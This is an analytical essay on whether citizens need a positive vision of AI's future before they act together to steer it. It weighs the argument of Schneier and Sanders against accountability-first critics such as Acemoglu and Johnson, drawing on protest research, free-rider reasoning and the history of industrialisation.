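# Does public action on AI need a positive vision of the future? The arguments and the record of industrialisation and climate politics

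## What the question asks

Some people who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) think warnings are not enough, and that citizens will act together to steer the technology only if someone shows them a future worth having. In *Scientists Need a Positive Vision for AI*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2025) made this case to scientists and drew a parallel with climate change. Critics reply that attractive visions have changed little by themselves, and that industrial technology benefited most people only after others forced its owners to share the gains.

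A positive vision is a concrete description of a future that people would want and could help to bring about. Public action is what citizens do together to change rules or institutions, such as voting, petitioning, organising, striking and protesting. The social psychologists van Stekelenburg and Klandermans define it more broadly in *A Social Psychology of Protest*, where they include the deliberate choice of a fairtrade chocolate bar. The narrower meaning is safer here, because a vision that changes what people buy may still not lead them to strike or protest.

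A company, owner or government is accountable when others can make it explain itself, pay for harm or change course. A hospital is accountable for its diagnostic software if it has to disclose errors, compensate patients they harm and switch the software off when a regulator orders it to, but not if it only publishes its values.

### Necessary, sufficient or merely helpful

"We need a positive vision" can mean that nobody will act without one (it is necessary), that people will act once they have one (it is sufficient), or that having one makes people somewhat more likely to act (it helps). Much of the disagreement comes from people switching between these meanings.

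Schneier and Sanders conclude that a positive vision is necessary: "we cannot create a positive future without a vision of what it looks like." Writers on sustainability have made equally strong claims. Resilience's *Why We Need Visions of a Sustainable and Desirable World*, which introduces a collection of 46 chapters, says there is "no hope" of reaching a good future until people create and share a picture of it. The usual reply is that a vision is not sufficient. When Artisian, a user of the discussion site Lemmy, posted the AI essay there, another user called Alphane Moon could think of no historical case in which a positive agenda "in of itself" made a difference. Both claims could be true, since a vision can be necessary without being sufficient.

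One successful movement without a vision would refute the reading on which a vision is necessary. Such a movement is easy to imagine, since van Stekelenburg and Klandermans define political protest as the expression of an objection. Residents who block an incinerator, for example, may agree only that they do not want the smoke. The word "concrete" matters because every demand implies some world in which it has been met. If a town without an incinerator counted as the residents' vision, no movement could ever lack one and the claim would be empty.

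A vision that many people admired but nobody acted on would count against the claim that a positive vision is sufficient for public action. Defenders of the claim could again reply afterwards that people did not admire the vision enough. Few serious advocates need that reply, because most don't claim that a vision is sufficient. Schneier and Sanders, for example, also ask scientists to reform the industry, document harmful uses and renovate institutions, which would be odd advice if a vision were enough.

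The helpful reading is the most plausible of the three and the hardest to test. A movement with a vision might have won without it, so a single case is weak evidence. Testing this reading requires comparing otherwise similar campaigns, or people randomly assigned to different messages. Even these comparisons only show how large the effect is and under what conditions it occurs. The effect could also be negative, because people who come to believe that a good future is on its way may see no reason to act. In *The social psychology of protest*, a review of the research, van Stekelenburg and Klandermans (2013) observed that grievances lie at the heart of every protest, yet grievances are common and protest is rare. A factor can therefore be present in every protest and still explain very little about who takes part.

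### Telling a vision from its neighbours

Iwaniec's *Crafting Sustainability Visions* (2013), a dissertation on city planning and sustainability, defines a vision as a desirable future state. The dissertation distinguishes this from a scenario, which is a possible future, from a prediction, which is a likely one, and from the pathway by which people might reach the desired state. Leuphana's *Visioning* (2020), a booklet for new university students, gives the weather forecast as the everyday example of a probable future.

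Take an invented case, machine interpreting in hospitals, and word it five ways.

| Kind of statement | Wording | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Vision | Anyone who walks into a public hospital can talk with the doctor in their own language, signed languages included, and gets a human interpreter on request. | People turn out not to want this, or could do nothing to bring it about. |
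| Forecast | By 2032, software will interpret at 70 percent of the appointments where doctor and patient share no language. | The figure for 2032 is different. |
| Plan | Test the software in twelve hospitals in 2027, publish the error rates, then legislate for a right to a human interpreter in 2029. | Officials miss the steps, or the steps lead somewhere else. |
| Slogan | Care in every language. | Almost nothing. It is too vague to fail. |
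| Sales promise | Buy our interpreter and halve your language costs within a year. | The hospital pays and the costs stay where they were. |

Visions, forecasts and sales promises are often worded alike, and a company can present a sales promise as a vision. One way to tell them apart is to ask who has to act. With a sales promise, someone has to buy the product; with a forecast, no one has to do anything; and with a vision that matters for public action, citizens have work to do.

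Readers confuse a vision with a plan or a forecast. In the comments on *Scientists Need a Positive Vision for AI* (2025), the copy of the essay on the blog Schneier on Security, one reader asked for a plan, hoping that people were enacting specific near-term ones. Another objected to a rosy forecast, suspecting a call for "rose-coloured glasses". Neither was objecting to a vision itself, though both raised fair questions for anyone who offers one.

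A vision need not be perfect either. In *Real Utopias as Destination, Process and Strategy*, the sociologist Erik Olin Wright notes that Thomas More coined "utopia" in 1516 to mean a good place that exists nowhere, and warns that searching for perfection can get in the way of improvement.

Using the planners' definitions would also ruin any test of whether visions move people. Iwaniec lists ten qualities of a good sustainability vision, including "motivational" and "shared". This is sensible advice for a city planner, but if a vision had to have these qualities to count as one, the sample would exclude every vision that moved nobody.

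### Wanting, acting and winning

An opinion poll measures what people want, a count of participants measures what they do, and a change in the law is some evidence that they succeeded. Advocates often present evidence of one of these as evidence of another.

Far more people can support a cause than act on it. Klandermans and Oegema (1987), in *Potentials, Networks, Motivations, and Barriers*, studied the Dutch campaign against the stationing of cruise missiles. *Micromobilization*, a teaching text on how people come to join movements, reports that 74 percent of the people they sampled opposed the missiles and 4 percent went to the big demonstration. Those who went had been in contact with the peace movement, knew others who were going, were not kept away by illness or work, and believed that the march would have some effect. They thought it might push the Dutch government to work against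 the arms race, but did not expect it to stop the missiles. A better picture of a peaceful Europe might have strengthened their belief that marching would have an effect, but it would not have given anyone a companion to go with or time off work.

*Micromobilization* also covers the residents around Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania nuclear plant that had an accident in 1979. Of those who agreed with the goals of the local protest organisation, 13 percent took part in its activities. The text calls the other 87 percent free riders, which seems too hasty. When researchers asked these non-participants for their reasons, 26 percent had not known that the organisation existed, and only 5 percent said that others could do the job. People may be reluctant to admit the second reason. Still, about a quarter of the non-participants needed to hear about the organisation more than they needed a vision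 of the future or an appeal to duty.

A movement that mobilises people still has to win changes in policy. *Free-Riding for Future* (Jarke-Neuert, Perino and Schwickert, 2021) followed adults in Germany's four largest cities through the global climate strike of 20 September 2019. About 35 percent of the 2,574 people who completed the first survey planned, or leaned towards planning, to join the local march. Of the 1,510 who stayed in the study to the end, 11 percent joined it. The strike reportedly drew 7.6 million people worldwide, making it the largest climate protest in history, but the paper found no solid evidence, as of 2021, on whether climate protest had changed climate policy. The strike therefore doesn't prove either that the movement worked or that marching does nothing.

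### Why people who all want something may all stay at home

The free-rider problem is that people are tempted to leave a shared effort to others because they benefit from its success either way. David Hume described it in the eighteenth century, observing that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow, but among a thousand each will look for an excuse to leave the work to the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* explains that it tends to arise when what each person gets depends mainly on what others contribute, each person gives up more by contributing than they get back from their own contribution, and one person's choice has little effect on anyone else's.

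Suppose a town has 1,000 adults, and every one of them wants the council to require human review of the software that allocates public housing. The rule is worth $100 to each of them. Turning up at the council meeting costs an evening, say $10. Each person who turns up raises the chance that the council adopts the rule by a tenth of a percentage point, so a full turnout makes it certain and an empty room makes it hopeless. One resident's expected result looks like this:

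| | Nobody else goes | All 999 others go |
|---|---|---|
| The resident goes | $0.10 − $10 = −$9.90 | $100 − $10 = $90 |
| The resident stays home | $0 | $99.90 |

Staying home leaves a person $9.90 better off in both columns, and at every turnout in between. So although nobody in the town is indifferent or misinformed, everyone stays home and gets nothing, when each could have had $90.

If someone described the fairer town so vividly that the rule seemed worth twice as much, attending would bring each resident an expected 20 cents instead of 10, still at a cost of $10. A purely self-interested resident would go only if the rule were worth more than $10,000 to them. The most obvious effect of a vision is to make people want the outcome more, which does little to solve this problem.

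A vision can still help by changing what the resident cares about. If the resident counts the neighbours' gains as well, the rule is worth $100,000 to the town, and one more person in the room adds an expected $100 of benefit for an evening that costs $10. In this example, the resident need only care about each neighbour's gain about a tenth as much as their own. A vision of a shared future might plausibly bring that about, where a list of private benefits would not. It might also make going worthwhile in itself, through pride, duty or good company, which would be enough if the resident valued that at more than $9.90. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this kind of solution, which changes what people prefer, "Socratic". Real people are seldom as selfish as the residents in the table, so a vision has some concern for others to build on, though the encyclopedia also notes that the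 pull of other people's good opinion weakens as groups grow.

Some solutions change the situation itself, such as shortening the meeting, fining the absentees or keeping the benefit from those who stayed away. A vision cannot do these things, which need an organisation or an authority. The economist Mancur Olson gave the example of a trade union that offers its members cheaper insurance, so they gain from joining whether or not the wider campaign succeeds.

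Expectations about other people complicate the calculation. A strike fails unless enough workers walk out, so organisers have to convince each worker that the others will. But van Stekelenburg and Klandermans point out that a worker who expects a huge turnout may decide that the strike can succeed without them. Jarke-Neuert and colleagues tested whether expecting a higher turnout makes people more or less likely to march. They asked their German respondents how many of the others would march, then told a randomly chosen two-thirds of them what share had said they planned to. People whose guesses had been too low raised their expectations of turnout by about 4 percentage points, and people whose guesses had been too high lowered theirs by between 5 and 6. On average, each extra percentage point of expected turnout reduced a person's chance of marching by about two-thirds of a point. In the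 raw survey answers, people who expected a higher turnout were slightly more likely to march, so without the random assignment the researchers would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

An experiment on protest in Hong Kong found the same result, but studies of mobile phones and protest across Africa, and of school protests in Chile, found that people were more likely to join when others around them did. None of this research tested a vision directly, but it does suggest that including a line like "millions are already with us" in one is risky.

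### What the two analogies are for

Advocates of a positive vision cite climate change as evidence that hope is needed. They argue that people heard warnings for decades and acted only when someone described a way out. This argument carries over to AI only if the climate record shows that hopeful visions came before action and helped to cause it, rather than merely appearing in the speeches of people who were already marching. Climate action also differs from factory reform in who benefits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that among individuals the climate problem is worse than a free-rider problem, because the people who must restrain themselves today are mostly not the people who will be spared. When the gains go to people not yet born, a picture of their lives may matter more than a vision of the future would to a factory worker who stands to get Saturday afternoons off.

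Critics use industrialisation to argue the opposite case, that power decides the outcome. They say the machines created great wealth, but most people got a decent share only once they had countervailing power, meaning organised groups such as unions, courts, voters and regulators strong enough to bargain with the owners or restrain them. This claim is mainly about whether action succeeds, whereas the climate analogy is mainly about whether people act, so the two arguments can address different questions. But a union has to recruit, and each potential member faces the calculation in the table above. If a picture of a better life helped unions recruit, the history of industrial power would also support the case for a positive vision.

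Steam engines began to drive British cotton mills in the 1780s, and steam factories spread over the following half-century. The Liverpool and Manchester Railway opened in 1830 and soon carried large numbers of passengers. The electric telegraph spread from the 1840s, and Samuel Morse's line between Washington and Baltimore opened in 1844. Ford started its moving assembly line for cars at Highland Park, Michigan, in 1913, and regular radio broadcasting followed in the 1920s. Alphane Moon's reply dated the upheaval to the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, and credited two world wars and the revolutionary regimes of the period with bringing about a settlement. But the railway had been open for 84 years when the first of those wars began in 1914, so the wars don't explain whatever passengers, workers and voters had already won by then.

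## The case that people need a future worth working for

Schneier, a security technologist, and Sanders, a data scientist, say they spend most of their time writing about how to reform AI development. Their essay, published in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum on 29 October 2025, opens with AI's harms: machine-made junk crowding out legitimate media, more precise weapons, exploited data labellers in poorer countries, companies using writers' and artists' work without paying, heavy energy demand, and the growing power of a few large firms. Even so, people often ask them to speak for the optimists, because the researchers they meet are so pessimistic.

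They back up this impression with two surveys. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* covered 1,013 people in the United States who had written papers or given talks for AI conferences, and 56 percent of them expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. Arizona State University surveyed 232 scientists in 2023 and found that concern about generative AI in daily life outweighed excitement by nearly three to one. These figures answer different questions, but Pew also asked its experts about AI in daily life. Among them, excitement outweighed concern by about three to one, with 47 percent more excited than concerned and 15 percent more concerned than excited. AI specialists and other scientists do seem to feel very differently about the technology.

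Newer polls are no more positive. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 52 percent of US adults were more concerned than excited about AI, while 9 percent were more excited than concerned. In a poll by the journal Nature the same year, 48 percent of the 1,907 scientists who answered felt negative about AI and 30 percent felt positive, though people with strong feelings may be more likely to answer a poll they see on a website or in a newsletter.

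Schneier and Sanders fear that the people who could steer AI will view it as a lost cause and "sit out that process". They don't claim that the pessimists are wrong. They give the climate comparison only one sentence, and conclude from it that scientists should show the good that AI could do, so that the public will work to bring it about.

Their examples are translation for neglected sign languages and African languages, software that helps legislators take in the views of many constituents, chatbots that talk with climate sceptics, scientific models at national laboratories, and the prediction of protein structures, which won a Nobel Prize in 2024. They say these uses are still at an early stage and imperfect. One reader of Schneier on Security thought the language example was too favourable to AI, and cited research finding that current models serve minority-language communities badly.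 People already use AI in all these ways. The examples show that good uses are possible, but they don't describe a future society, so the essay calls for a positive vision more than it offers one.

Schneier and Sanders end the essay by calling on scientists to reform the industry, partly by favouring developers who keep to ethical norms; to resist harmful uses by documenting them; to use AI responsibly to help the communities they serve; and to renovate institutions such as universities, professional societies and democratic organisations before AI disrupts them. Only responsible use is mainly about benefits, while the other tasks concern harms or institutions. Schneier and Sanders want a positive vision because they think too few people will work on reform without one.

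They don't set out their reasoning step by step, but the general case, which others share, runs roughly like this:

1. People act together only for an end they can picture.
2. Most of the pictures of AI that reach them are bleak.
3. Bleak pictures make them give up.
4. Someone therefore has to supply good pictures.

### Acting for an end one can picture

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that a plan for fighting fires is not enough to rally people, who also need something to fight for. Fear motivates, he writes, but "we need hope as well". He wants a future in which everyone gains, because that gives people who are now squabbling a reason to cooperate.

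This idea is much older than AI. *Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026) traces it through several theorists. Fred Polak, a Dutch sociologist writing in 1955, thought that societies with vivid and attractive images of the future invest, build and organise around them. The German philosopher Ernst Bloch saw utopia as a force that anticipates social change and gives it direction. The sociologist Ruth Levitas holds that people have to be able to imagine a better world before they can imagine political alternatives. Polak's claim is the boldest and the hardest to check, since a society's success may produce its bright images of the future rather than result from them.

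One objection is that people often act to stop something they oppose, as residents do when they block an incinerator. Opinion on AI seems to fit this pattern. Only 17 percent of the US public in Pew Research Center's 2024 survey expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, yet about six in ten worried more that the government would regulate it too little than too much. Experts were far more optimistic about AI, and 56 percent of them had the same worry about regulation. People don't seem to need a positive view of AI's future to want rules, though the survey doesn't show whether they would act to get them.

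Joel Lehman, a machine-learning researcher, and Amanda Ngo argue in The Gradient's *We Need Positive Visions for AI Grounded in Wellbeing* that preventing harm no longer works as a guide once a technology has changed what people were trying to protect. A school can ban AI from essays or use it to raise graduation rates, but neither choice settles what schooling is for when pupils will graduate into a different world. Lehman and Ngo suggest critical thinking, a sense of agency and social belonging as possible aims, and expect communities to disagree.

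Lehman and Ngo propose human wellbeing as the common standard. Philosophers have never agreed on a definition of it, but Lehman and Ngo think there is enough agreement on its ingredients, such as close relationships, meaningful work and a sense of growth, to start measuring how AI affects them. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2025), Lehman gave the example of Replika, an app that offers users an artificial companion. If its makers optimise for market demand, it may say whatever makes people feel good without helping them to connect with anyone else. Without some idea of what good companionship is, a critic will struggle to explain what is wrong with a product its users like.

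I think this supports a weaker version of the premise, that people can stop something without picturing what comes next but need that picture to choose a replacement. That is a reason to expect a vision to give a movement direction, but only indirectly to expect more people to join.

### Where the good pictures went

The people who build AI keep producing hopeful visions of the future, so it may seem odd to complain of a shortage. Amodei, for example, predicts in his essay that AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten, defeat most diseases and help lift billions out of poverty.

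In *A more interesting upside of AI*, the literary scholar Ted Underwood (2025) explains why such promises can fail to inspire people. Underwood describes friends who are normally forward-looking but who find talk of AI depressing, and blames a "surprising void" where a positive vision ought to be. Aeroplanes dropped bombs and warmed the climate, but they also let people fly, so people could see both benefits and harms and imagine shifting the balance. A superintelligence that makes the decisions doesn't have the same appeal, Underwood argues, because "it's not clear what we get to do in this picture".

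Underwood prefers to think of AI as a cultural technology, like writing. Writing let people step back from speech and rearrange it, and AI models may let them do the same with styles, genres and habits of thought. Users of the image generator Midjourney can already build a new visual style by choosing between pairs of pictures, then apply it as strongly as they like. Underwood admits such a future could be very dark, but doubts it would be boring. This vision gives ordinary users something to explore, but their exploring would put no pressure on a company or a government.

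The people best placed to describe good futures have also had reasons not to. Rudolf and Florence observe in an Effective Altruism Forum essay that AI safety researchers used to talk about colonising the universe and now rarely mention benefits. Those who fear extinction concentrate on avoiding it, those who work on policy don't want to look weird, and recent progress has drawn others into practical machine-learning research. Amodei gives similar reasons for usually talking about risks. He doesn't want to sound like a propagandist, a prophet or a science-fiction fan.

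The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, has tried to fill the gap with a programme called *Envisioning Positive Futures with Technology*. The programme has included a 2022 contest to invent worlds, a screenwriting competition, a podcast about life in 2045 and, in 2025, a website with 13 scenarios, some good and some bad. The institute holds that hopeful stories guide innovation, and cites Star Trek as an example. But that argument is about inventors, and gives little evidence on whether a story can get citizens to organise.

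The most direct evidence that positive visions of the future are scarce comes from Budapest, where Vicsek and Pinter interviewed 60 undergraduates aged 19 to 23. They interviewed 30 before the release of ChatGPT, between October 2021 and April 2022, and another 30 after it, between October 2024 and February 2025. They excluded students of science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and anyone working in IT. To separate what students could imagine from what they expected, the interviewers asked each one to describe a bad and a good long-term future with AI and robots, however unlikely, and in another part of the interview to say what would probably happen.

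Students readily described bad futures, such as uprisings, machine dictatorships and humans with nothing useful left to do, often just by naming a film. When asked for a distant negative future, one said, "Like the Matrix!" Fifty of the 60 students brought up science fiction unprompted at some point, although only 15 reported liking it. One said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it."

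The students' good futures were mostly vague. They hoped for better healthcare and safer countries, or imagined a slightly more convenient present in which robots wash the dishes and lights respond to spoken commands. A few gave more detail, but more than half of the students said the negative future was easier to talk about. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the AI futures imagination gap. They attribute it to a lack of stories, since the students could draw on dozens of films about catastrophe but hardly any about a good society.

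Yet the students did not expect the futures they found easiest to imagine. Most thought the films contained some truth but exaggerated it wildly, and placed the worst outcomes 100 to 200 years away. The modest future of household robots seemed achievable to them. Students in the later wave, many of whom had used ChatGPT or similar tools, relied less on films and talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair automated decisions. A few students had reacted against the films' gloom and become more positive about AI.

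Sixty students in one city can't represent the public, and the two waves involved different people, so ChatGPT may not explain every difference between them. Vicsek and Pinter also didn't compare AI with other topics. Good futures may be harder to describe than bad ones on almost any topic, and one student suggested this, saying that a world where everyone is happy offers less drama. The main limit here is that the study didn't measure public action. Vicsek and Pinter argue that people who lack good visions will be less able to shape the future, but they didn't check whether students who described good futures in detail were more likely to vote, join a group or protest.

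### Whether gloom makes people give up

Schneier and Sanders have evidence that many scientists feel bad about AI, but they give none that those scientists withdraw from the work of steering it. Feeling bad about AI doesn't stop people from using it. In Nature's poll, 66 percent of respondents used AI tools in their research at least monthly, though nearly half disliked AI. But scientists who use AI tools may still withdraw from steering the industry that makes them, so the poll doesn't refute the fear that they will.

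People may also feel resigned because AI seems inevitable, even if they don't expect a catastrophe. In the poll, nearly 60 percent felt that they would fall behind if they did not use AI. Alexander Gibson, a doctoral student in Queensland, said that researchers who want to stay competitive have no choice about adopting some of the tools. Optimists can spread this feeling too. Rudolf and Florence complain that the leading figure of effective accelerationism, a movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible, tells people that they cannot stop the acceleration and might as well embrace it. Someone who believed this would have as little reason to organise as someone who believed that everyone was doomed.

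Frightening visions of the future can also move people to act. Rudolf and Florence report that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has credited Eliezer Yudkowsky, perhaps the best-known person warning of AI catastrophe, with getting him interested in AI. They use the story to warn that predictions of doom can be self-fulfilling. It is also an example of a bleak vision prompting a great deal of action, though not the kind Yudkowsky wanted.

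The Budapest interviews also point to a different harm, complacency. A student who places the robot uprising two centuries away has no reason to despair or to act today. Vicsek and Pinter add that people may dismiss real concerns about AI because they sound like a film plot. A cheerful picture of the future could make this complacency worse.

Defenders of a positive vision can fall back on a narrower claim that people give up when a picture of the future is bleak and also leaves them nothing to do. This fits the words "lost cause" better than a general complaint about pessimism. Psychologists can also test it, and they have run experiments on how imagined futures affect what people are willing to do.

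### Who supplies the picture, and what it is for

Even if hopeless pictures of the future make people give up, an attractive one won't necessarily help. Levitas distinguishes three functions of utopia: change, criticism and compensation. A picture of a fairer hospital might lead patients to campaign for it (change), make them notice what is wrong with the one they have (criticism), or just console them while they wait (compensation). Advocates of a positive vision need it to prompt change and can make good use of criticism, but a vision that only consoles would work against them.

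Amodei's essay is most precise about medicine, where researchers and machines would do most of the work and citizens would have comparatively little to do. He calls his ideas about government, where the public would matter most, "somewhat vague". He thinks nobody has yet done a good job of envisioning how people will make a living once AI can do nearly everything, and he expects that people will have to fight for a good answer. He also says that market forces will deliver many of AI's benefits anyway, whereas human choices can greatly change the risks. He gives this as a reason for Anthropic to talk mostly about risks, and it is a good one, but it also weakens the case for using the benefits to rouse the public, because people have little reason to organise for something they expect the market to bring them.

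It also matters whose vision it is. Companies can use visions of the future as political instruments, and Vicsek and Pinter warn against positive ones that whitewash technology firms' agendas or reflect only the interests of wealthy people in rich countries. They want several competing visions, with marginalised groups helping to write them. One method they favour is backcasting, in which a group agrees on a future it wants and then works backwards to the steps that would lead there. This would at least encourage people to do more than take comfort in the vision, since someone has to take each step. So far, such exercises have mostly taken place in expert workshops and universities.

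A sceptic could still say that a positive vision is the wrong remedy for people who have never heard of the group they might join, as was the case for many around Three Mile Island. Lehman and Ngo concede that a vision alone cannot overcome the profit motive, institutional inertia and industry's capture of regulators, but reply that every movement has to start somewhere. Morley, a reader of Schneier on Security, argued that a good outcome takes great effort, political influence and sacrifice by comfortable people, while a bad one takes no effort. Advocates can accept this and still ask why comfortable people would sacrifice anything for a future that nobody has described to them.

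## The case that accountability comes first

Critics argue that comfortable people make sacrifices because somebody forces them to. In the Lemmy thread that Artisian started, Alphane Moon credited world wars and revolutions, not a positive agenda "in of itself", with bringing industrial society into balance. Alphane Moon used AI at work and was not hostile to it, but asked what a vision would change while nobody can hold the oligarchs who dominate the industry accountable. Artisian suggested that a vision might shorten the bad years, but admitted to having little enthusiasm for that defence.

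The claim about wars needs a historical test, but the point about accountability doesn't depend on that claim. Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), have made the point about accountability at book length.

### Why higher output need not raise wages

In *Power and Progress*, Acemoglu and Johnson (2023) dispute an idea they call the productivity bandwagon. On this view, better machines let each worker produce more, so firms expand and hire, and their competition for workers pushes up wages without anyone having to force firms to share the gains. Acemoglu and Johnson accept that this sometimes happens, but argue that firms may not hire more workers, and that wages may not rise even if they do.

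Hiring depends on marginal productivity, which is what one more worker would add, rather than on average output. Suppose 100 people in a factory make 1,000 chairs a day, and one more person would add ten. The owner installs robots, and now 20 people make 1,200 chairs. Output per worker has risen from 10 to 60, but if the robots do most of the work, a twenty-first person might add only one chair, so the owner has less reason to hire. A tool that lets a mechanic do finer work, or a machine that creates new jobs for people to do, gives employers more reason to hire. Acemoglu and Johnson are especially critical of "so-so automation" such as self-checkout, which shifts the scanning from cashiers to shoppers and saves too little to create jobs elsewhere.

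Even firms that want more labour may not pay more for it. Slave owners in the American South forced people to work, so the cotton gin made slavery more savage instead of enriching the people who picked the cotton. Employers who don't have to compete for workers have no need to raise pay, and workers in eighteenth-century Britain often went to jail for trying to take a better job. In a company with unusually large profits, wages depend partly on bargaining. The owners of American baseball teams collected growing television revenues in the 1950s and 1960s without paying their players much, until the players found ways to bargain harder.

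China's garment workers are an awkward case for this account. As the economics writer Noah Smith pointed out in Noahpinion's *Book review*, they worked with later versions of the machines that supposedly impoverished British workers, yet their wages soared. China doesn't allow independent unions, so organised labour is an unlikely explanation. Acemoglu and Johnson could reply that exports created enough demand for workers for productivity gains to raise wages. That would be consistent with their economics, but they would also be conceding that wages can rise a long way without countervailing power. They would be conceding less about whether safety, or workers' say in how the factory runs, can improve without it.

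### One promoter, two canals

Acemoglu and Johnson think that when the owners of a technology keep most of the gains, other people often go along because the powerful persuade them to. Their main example is Ferdinand de Lesseps, the French diplomat behind the Suez Canal.

Lesseps took up an existing idea when he promoted the canal. Prosper Enfantin, who led the followers of the French social theorist Henri de Saint-Simon, believed that a canal at Suez would enrich Europe, Egypt and India together. His group arrived in Egypt in 1833, but he never persuaded its ruler, Mohammed Ali, who feared upsetting the balance between the European powers and his Ottoman overlord. Lesseps offered much the same vision but had better access. While a diplomat in Egypt, he had befriended Ali's overweight teenage son by taking him riding and feeding him pasta. When the son came to power in 1854, he granted Lesseps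 the concession.

Lesseps was also a good salesman. In 1858 about 23,000 people bought shares, 21,000 of them French, although one share cost more than the average French person earned in a year. The Egyptian government forced peasants to do the digging. About 60,000 men at a time were working on the canal or travelling to or from it, for less than half the market wage. The British government, which disliked the canal for commercial and strategic reasons, pressed Egypt's next ruler to end the forced labour. In 1864 the French emperor, acting as arbitrator, let Egypt withdraw the labourers if it compensated the company. Lesseps then turned to new dredging machines, which did about three-quarters of the main excavation, and the canal opened in 1869. Outside pressure had ended the forced labour and pushed the company towards better technology, though those applying it had their own motives.

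In 1879 Lesseps told a congress in Paris that a canal through Panama would be easier to build than the Suez Canal. He had handpicked many of the delegates. He insisted on digging the canal at sea level, without locks, through mountains at least 300 feet high. The congress estimated the cost at 1.2 billion francs. Lesseps cut the estimate to about 650 million, and his company paid for favourable press coverage. Eighty thousand investors bought between one and five shares each.

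Digging began in 1881, and malaria and yellow fever soon followed. Lesseps denied there was an epidemic. He did not agree to build locks until October 1887, and the company collapsed the next year. By 1889 about 22,000 people had died.

The Americans who took over in 1904 started with nearly the same equipment and made many of the same mistakes. But politicians at home cared about the setbacks, and the government replaced the project's leaders. The new managers cleared mosquito breeding sites, and engineers flooded the highlands to make a lake that ships could reach through locks. Conditions for the labourers remained hard, and Acemoglu and Johnson use the American canal only as an example of a project whose leaders had to respond to failure.

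The "colossal failure" that Acemoglu and Johnson describe is Lesseps's venture in Panama, not the canal that the Americans finished. Smith calls Panama a poor example because the canal has helped to make Panamanians richer than their neighbours, but that objection doesn't apply to Lesseps's venture. A better objection is that Suez and Panama differed in terrain, rainfall and disease, so comparing them can't show how much of the disaster Lesseps's vision caused. Lesseps also twice persuaded tens of thousands of people to risk their savings on an attractive future, which counts against the view that such futures don't motivate anyone. But those people were investing, and investors can act on a vision without organising to change any rules.

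### Who gets a hearing

Acemoglu and Johnson attribute influence like Lesseps's to appealing ideas and control of the agenda. Success brings status, and people with status are listened to and can decide which options everyone else considers. In the 2008 financial crisis, American bankers presented the choice as rescuing the banks on generous terms or ruining the economy. The government could have supported the banks without letting shareholders and executives profit, but the bankers left that option out. The insurer AIG received $182 billion in public support and still paid nearly half a billion dollars in bonuses.

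Smith thinks this definition of power is too broad. He argues that if power is whatever decides which of two people gets a loaf of bread, as Acemoglu and Johnson suggest, then it explains every outcome and can't help identify causes. He also doubts that winning an argument in a democracy is the same kind of power as owning slaves. These are fair criticisms of the general definition, but the narrower claim about agendas is easier to defend, because historians can check who took part in a decision and which options the participants left out.

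### A changed story, and the power to use it

Acemoglu and Johnson still do not reject visions. They ask for a changed narrative, along with countervailing power and policies that redirect technology. They take this formula from the American Progressive movement of the early twentieth century, in which journalists changed public opinion and organisers turned it into reform. The Irish Times (2023) noted that they also cite climate change and HIV/AIDS as more recent cases in which a new narrative led to better policy.

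However, a changed narrative isn't necessarily a positive vision, so evidence that stories matter doesn't always show that hopeful stories do. Ida Tarbell, the journalist they credit most, wrote about price-fixing and intimidation by Standard Oil. Her articles changed what readers thought a company should be free to do, without describing a better future.

Acemoglu and Johnson are also inconsistent about whether power or vision comes first. In their prologue they say that social power has to shift before a vision that includes more people can take hold. Yet in their account of the Progressives, the new story came first and the organising built on it. Vision and power probably strengthen each other. If so, "accountability first" is better as a claim about what decides the outcome than about the order of events.

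They now have a positive vision of their own. MIT advertises the book as providing "the vision needed to reshape how we innovate". In *Building pro-worker AI*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) called for AI that makes human skills and expertise more valuable. Their longer paper, *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, considers nine policy directions, including tax reform, antitrust enforcement and intellectual property rights in workers' expertise. The economist Joshua Gans, who also wants technology to make incomes more equal, replied that he still didn't know what pro-worker AI was. Software that lets a junior nurse do more may make a senior nurse's experience less valuable, and the definition alone doesn't settle whether such software is pro-worker.

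### Marx and Engels against the utopians

Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels had a similar quarrel with other socialists. In the *Communist Manifesto* (1848), they criticised Saint-Simon, Charles Fourier and Robert Owen, each of whom had designed a more harmonious society. Marx and Engels complained that these men saw workers as the class that suffered most but not as people who could free themselves. The utopians therefore appealed to everyone, especially the rich, believing that anyone who understood the plan would want it. They avoided political struggle and hoped to win people over with small model communities, which Marx and Engels expected to fail. Marx later declined to set out detailed plans for a future society, which he likened to writing recipes for the "cook-shops of the future".

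The later careers of Saint-Simon's followers give this criticism some support. Saint-Simon wanted to put "men of genius" at the top of society, and Acemoglu and Johnson stress that he also believed firmly in private property. His followers were most successful at founding railway companies and banks in the 1840s. Investors funded the parts of his vision that promised them a return, and Lesseps brought the same confidence in engineers to the Panama canal project.

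But Marx and Engels had a vision too. In the *Manifesto* they demanded a graduated income tax, free schooling and an end to children's factory labour, and they looked forward to an association in which everyone could develop freely. They also said the utopian socialists' criticism of society helped to educate workers. They disagreed with the utopians mainly about who would create the better society and whether the rich would agree to it.

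### Visions that serve the powerful

Governments and companies also use visions, and the sociology of expectations studies how these visions shape a technology before anyone knows whether it will work. Harro van Lente, a Dutch scholar in this field, described how a promise can become a requirement once funders accept it, because engineers then have to deliver it and rivals have to keep up.

Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and politics at Harvard, introduced a related idea, the sociotechnical imaginary, which is institutions' shared picture of a desirable future built on technology. They use this picture to justify what they do. A ministry that has put billions into such a future has a reason to keep believing in it. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) cites research on AI policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments presented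 AI as inevitable and disruptive. The researchers argued that such stories make it hard for countries to change course, because investments have to earn returns and promises have to be kept.

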